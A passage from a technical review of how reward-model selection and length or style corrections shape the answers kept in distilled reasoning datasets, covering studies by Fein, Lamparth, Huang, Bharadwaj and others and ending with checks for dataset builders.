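In a cleaner test of what students pick up, Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on three versions of the same dataset, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of several attempts at each question. Students trained on the shortest attempts wrote shorter reasoning and were more accurate. Those trained on the longest took longer to reason, with no significant gain in accuracy. The students therefore learned the selected style, although the attempts were selected by length rather than by a reward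 model's scores.

Padarha's scoring rule combines correctness, length and format. A correct answer earns between 1 and 2 points, with shorter answers earning more, and a wrong answer earns between −1 and 0. Following the prescribed format adds another point. No wrong answer can outscore a correct one, but among correct answers, format can change the score by as much as length can. A student model trained only on the top-scoring answers would therefore be trained mostly on short, correctly formatted ones.

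A language model that grades reasoning is harder to inspect than a written rule. The one used for Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 graded reasoning on its coherence, lack of repetition, and consistency with the image. Such a grader may also favor confident or polished wording, but the report does not measure this.

### Checked math and scored chat in one dataset

Large reasoning datasets often include ordinary chat, which needs another kind of selection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built one such dataset, AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, with 1.4 million examples. They compared math answers with reference results and ran code against test cases. For other tasks, they used a reward model and a general language model to score the final answer without the working, and removed low-scoring examples. The reward model rates correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the paper doesn't specify whether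 verbosity raises or lowers the total. The abstract calls the verification rigorous, while the limitations section says the answers have not been rigorously verified.

Filtering by a reward model's score is selection by a threshold rather than best-of-n, so the pass-or-fail formula applies, with $c = 1$ for scores above the cutoff. If scores and the feature are jointly normal within a prompt and half of the answers pass, the shift is $0.80\,\rho\sigma$, where $\rho$ is now the feature's correlation with the score. If a tenth pass, the shift is $1.75\,\rho\sigma$, about the same as for best-of-16. A reward model's preferences can therefore enter the chat part of a dataset even though nobody ranks the candidates.

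With a single cutoff for all prompts, selection also depends on how high each prompt's answers generally score, which doesn't affect best-of-n. Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed low-scoring examples, so they may have lost prompts whose answers generally score low. Tian and colleagues used the same reward model but sampled again until an answer passed. This keeps more prompts, but selection is strongest on those where the teacher's answers usually score low.

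Other chat data comes from earlier projects. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, part of DeepSeek-R1's non-reasoning training data appears to come from the dataset used for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. The style of those examples depends on how the developers of the earlier dataset chose them.

The most direct way to compare reward models with correctness checks would be to apply both to the same candidates and count the style features in the winners. A limited search found no study that does this. The closest is a test by Zhou and colleagues of whether reward models can recognize correct answers. They collected 3,740 answers to 204 hard math problems, half of them correct, and removed the working. Reward models and language-model judges that don't reason before judging classified 55.1% to 69.1% of the answers correctly, where guessing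 would give 50%. For reward models that give a single score, Zhou and colleagues chose the cutoff that produced the best accuracy, which inflates the results. But they used one cutoff for all the problems, and a reward model might do better at ranking answers to the same problem.

Reward models and correctness checks also often select different answers on easier material. In Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test on school math, even the newer reward models often picked wrong answers, while a verifier would have picked a correct one whenever the 64 included one. Neither test recorded the length or layout of the answers each method would have kept.

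Even a study that did so would have to use prompts with checkable answers, and most chat prompts have none. Comparing the checked and scored parts of an existing dataset doesn't solve this, because they differ in task as well as in selection method. In Tian and colleagues' data, math accounts for 29.5% of the examples but 33% to 41% of the tokens, depending on the teacher, so math answers are 13% to 39% longer than the average example. Comparing them with the chat answers could wrongly suggest that correctness checks favor length, because math problems take more working.

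## Can the bias be removed before the data are selected?

When answers can't be checked for correctness, a developer can keep the reward model and try to correct its scores. Researchers have subtracted the estimated effect of length from each score, removed a direction from the reward model's internal state, and retrained the reward model on rewritten answers. Each method reduces the bias it targets, at least on the measure its developers chose. When researchers used corrected scores to select answers, the effect on quality was mostly small and varied between reward models.

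### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length,

$$r(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + b(|y|),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve to a large collection of scored answers. At each length, the fit uses the answers closest in length, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and draws a straight line through them. It then repeats the process with less weight on outliers. The corrected score is the original score minus the height of the curve. This needs no new labels or training, and 300,000 scored answers take about 30 seconds on one processor.

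The curve measures the bonus only if true quality doesn't depend on length, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. Otherwise, subtracting the curve also removes credit that fuller answers deserve.

Correcting for length can make a reward model less accurate on some comparisons. With Shinoda and colleagues' correction, FsfairX improved greatly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but lost almost as much on the easy ones, so the average of the two barely changed, from 69.1% to 69.9%. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result from Bu and colleagues (2025), who tested two other ways of separating length from quality. Both reduced the correlation with length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

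Huang and colleagues' own results are more favorable. Across 33 reward models on the original RewardBench, the average magnitude of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining the curve with a fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and the largest loss was about one point. The fixed penalty alone was less reliable because reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can overwhelm one model's scores and hardly affect another's. Fitting the curve to the number of headers, lists and bold passages instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

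Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores for preference training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers, and they trained chat models on these pairs with DPO. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts statistically for differences in length. Compared with training on the original scores, the correction raised this win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. Training on the original scores had lengthened Llama's answers from 1,967 characters to over 2,400. They report that the correction preserved length while improving quality.

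Distillation might benefit less, because much of the lengthening under DPO seems to come from DPO itself. Both reward models in this experiment, FsfairX and a version of GRM, also had a strong bias toward longer responses, so there was more to correct than in many newer reward models.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit a reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers that its output layer turns into a score. Lamparth and colleagues group this method with an earlier one by Papadatos and Freedman (2024). Both methods use linear probes, which are directions in the hidden state that track a feature.

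To find the direction for length, they run the reward model on long and short answers to the same questions, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction $p$. For any new answer with hidden state $h$, they then compute

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. If the output layer is linear with weights $w$, this changes the score by $-\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. The correction therefore removes a bonus if the output layer rewards the direction, removes a penalty if it penalizes the direction, and does nothing if the output layer ignores it.

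Reward models differ in whether they favor or penalize length. Fein and colleagues built a direction from concise and padded solutions to school math problems, then removed it from all five reward models. Removing it reduced DeBERTa's preference for padding and the newer models' penalty against it. On RewardBench 2, the pooled correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, because the correction reduced a penalty for padding in a model that tended to score longer answers higher on that benchmark. Removing a direction learned from padded math solutions can therefore fail to reduce length bias in ordinary chat.

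The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that it doesn't significantly reduce accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, roughly the spread among the five best reward models on the leaderboard.

They treated hedging the same way, defining the direction with answers that did or didn't include "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". After the correction, every reward model favored the direct version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it hadn't. A developer would want this, but the test used the same phrase that defined the direction. They also looked at 257 cases from RewardBench 2, where the answers are more varied, in which the correction changed the preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred answers at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40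 for the old ones, which is a modest increase, as intended.

For confidence ratings, the best strength for removing the direction depended on the reward model. Full removal raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386. It lowered Skywork-Llama's from 0.350 to 0.129, whereas removal at half strength left it almost unchanged. A developer would need labelled examples to choose the strength.

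Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. After the correction, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted 16.0% of wrong suggestions on BigBench, down from 36.5%. But on questions it had got wrong by itself, it also accepted fewer right suggestions (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On school math, the corrected AllenAI model accepted more wrong suggestions (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer right ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

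Fein and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and helpful agreement don't occupy clearly separate directions in the hidden state. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart, which scored between 0.49 and 0.77 depending on the reward model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained to tell long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Removing a general tendency to agree therefore also removes agreement with users who are right.

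### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward model. They added counterfactual pairs to existing preference data, in which one version of an answer had more of an unwanted feature, such as jargon or vagueness. They labelled that version as worse and fine-tuned the reward model on the expanded data. Because the two versions differ in little else, a reward model can learn from these pairs that readers dislike jargon itself, which it can't learn from ordinary comparisons.

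Averaged over the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench accuracy stayed competitive.

Retraining halved the gap but reduced disagreement by only about a sixth. A reward model that picks the jargon-heavy version too often sometimes chooses it when people don't and, less often, rejects it when people do. The gap is the difference between these two error rates, and total disagreement is their sum. The averages imply that the rate of the second error rose from about 9.5% to 11.3% of pairs. Retraining therefore seems to have lowered the general preference for these features without making the reward models better at recognizing when readers want them.

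The label also needs to match readers' preferences. Readers mostly rejected added jargon and length, so marking those versions as worse makes sense. But they favored the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten, so marking versions with lists as worse would teach the reward model to disagree with them.

### What happens when corrected scores choose the answers

Fein et al. and Lamparth et al. report the same results from a best-of-64 comparison of the curve and the removed direction. The two papers share three authors, including both lead authors, so this is one experiment, run by people who developed one of the two methods.

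The candidates were the ones described earlier, 64 per prompt from a small Llama model. The researchers fitted both corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 others. They computed a new direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, rather than reusing the one from the math problems. The win rates below compare answers chosen with corrected scores against answers chosen with the original scores, so 50% means no change.

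| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After subtracting curve | After removing direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
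| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Removing the direction cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the win rate for four of the five reward models. Subtracting the curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but increased the size of the within-prompt correlation for three of the four newer models. By the Gaussian formula, best-of-64 with the corrected Skywork-Qwen-0.6B would shorten the chosen answers by about 0.53 standard deviations, instead of lengthening them by 0.21.

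The curve fails here because it includes differences between prompts, which don't affect best-of-n selection. A developer with many candidates per prompt could first subtract each prompt's average score and average length, then fit the curve to what remains. Neither paper reports testing this. The direction has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers built it from answers to the same prompt.

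A smaller correlation with length did not reliably mean better answers. Removing the direction left the AllenAI model almost neutral on length but gave it the lowest win rate in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation after the curve was subtracted, yet its win rate rose slightly. Most win rates are also close to 50%. The researchers report that most differences are statistically significant using AlpacaEval's own standard errors. A simple count of wins over 512 independent comparisons would have a standard error of about two percentage points, or less if many selections were unchanged.

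On school math, where correctness is easier to judge, removing the direction raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models stayed at about 69.4% on average. They had little to gain because their scores had hardly depended on length in these problems. Subtracting the curve lowered the average to 61.2%, mainly because the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

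These tests used selected answers, so they are more relevant to a distilled dataset than benchmark scores are. However, they covered only length and didn't count hedges, headings or agreement in the answers selected using the corrected scores.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that those uncounted features may change when a developer corrects for length. Long answers tend to contain more hedging, so a preference for length partly offsets a preference for confidence. Removing the preference for length removes that offset. They call the result reward bias substitution.

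The Gaussian formula shows how this works in best-of-n. Suppose that a reward model computes

$$r = 0.3L + 0.3C + Q,$$

where $L$ is length, $C$ is expressed confidence and $Q$ is quality, each with a standard deviation of one among the candidates. Quality is unrelated to the other two, while length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Best-of-64 then raises length and confidence by about 0.34 standard deviations each. A developer can make length exactly neutral by subtracting $0.15L$, which is the slope of the score against length. The chosen answers are then no longer than ordinary ones, but the increase in confidence grows from 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. A check that measured only length would show complete success.

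The effect of correcting a reward model's bias depends on how features such as length and quality are related in the teacher's own candidate answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't predict this effect, even with perfect quality labels. Their proof considers four starting models trained by reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, correction and benchmark scores in every case. If a starting model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes the trained model worse, but if they tend to be worse, the correction improves it. If length is also related to confidence, confidence shifts too. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the correction on answers from the teacher that will supply the data.

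They also demonstrate the problem in real training runs. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning on scores from Skywork-Llama, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table shows the averages. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right, and the trivia questions require a written answer.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
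|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the model became less accurate on trivia and more confident. Training without the penalty had little effect on trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes. The intermediate results are too uncertain to show a clear change.

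Most of the increase in overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and only four of those points came from higher stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging and left the reward for confidence in place, but they didn't measure whether confidence had more influence on the scores during training. The penalty may also have damaged the model's recall of facts in some other way.

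This experiment used reinforcement learning rather than distillation, and it repeatedly updated the model that wrote the answers. One round of best-of-n only chooses among answers the teacher already writes. The experiment is therefore evidence that a length correction can have side effects, but it doesn't show how large they would be in a distilled dataset.

Favoring shorter answers might also increase agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight chat models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the post, so a correction that favors shorter answers could select more endorsements on prompts like these. The penalty in the training run had no significant effect on sycophancy,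 but the sycophancy test measured whether the model abandoned factual answers when challenged, not how it judged personal conflicts.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none met their standard for showing that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. The standard, which they set themselves, is demanding because it requires measuring both quality and the untargeted features after selection or training. Twelve of the works reported better quality at that stage but didn't track the untargeted features.

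### Checks for a dataset builder

Such checks take fairly little extra compute with best-of-n selection, because the developer has already generated the candidates. If they keep the rejected answers and their scores, they can test a correction by ranking the same answers again.

1. For each prompt, record the answer chosen by the original scores, the one chosen by the corrected scores, and one chosen at random.
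2. Count several features in all three sets, including length, headings, lists, bold text, hedges and agreement with the user. The difference from the random set shows what selection changed, and the difference between the two selected sets shows what the correction changed.
3. Ask readers to compare answers from the three sets without knowing how each was chosen. Where prompts have checkable answers, measure correctness too.

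Comparing the selected answers with the average of all the candidates on 1,000 prompts measures a shift in style to within about 0.06 standard deviations. Quality is harder to measure, because 1,000 independent reader judgments have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is larger than most of the gains in the best-of-64 tests.

The measure of quality has to be separate from the reward model. Another reward model may have the same biases, and the chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favored vague and sycophantic answers more than people did. Lamparth and colleagues warn that even a length-controlled win rate can change when only the length of the answers changes.

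They also recommend applying the correction at several strengths. If quality improves at half strength but falls at full strength, the full correction went too far. If it falls at every strength, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and the developer should not correct for it. Testing each strength requires a new training run in reinforcement learning but only a new ranking in best-of-n.

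A developer should repeat the checks for each new teacher, since the relationships among length, confidence and quality may differ. The checks will miss any feature that nobody thought to count, such as the planted word in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. To look for such features, a developer can train a simple classifier to tell selected answers from random ones and inspect the words and symbols it relies on.
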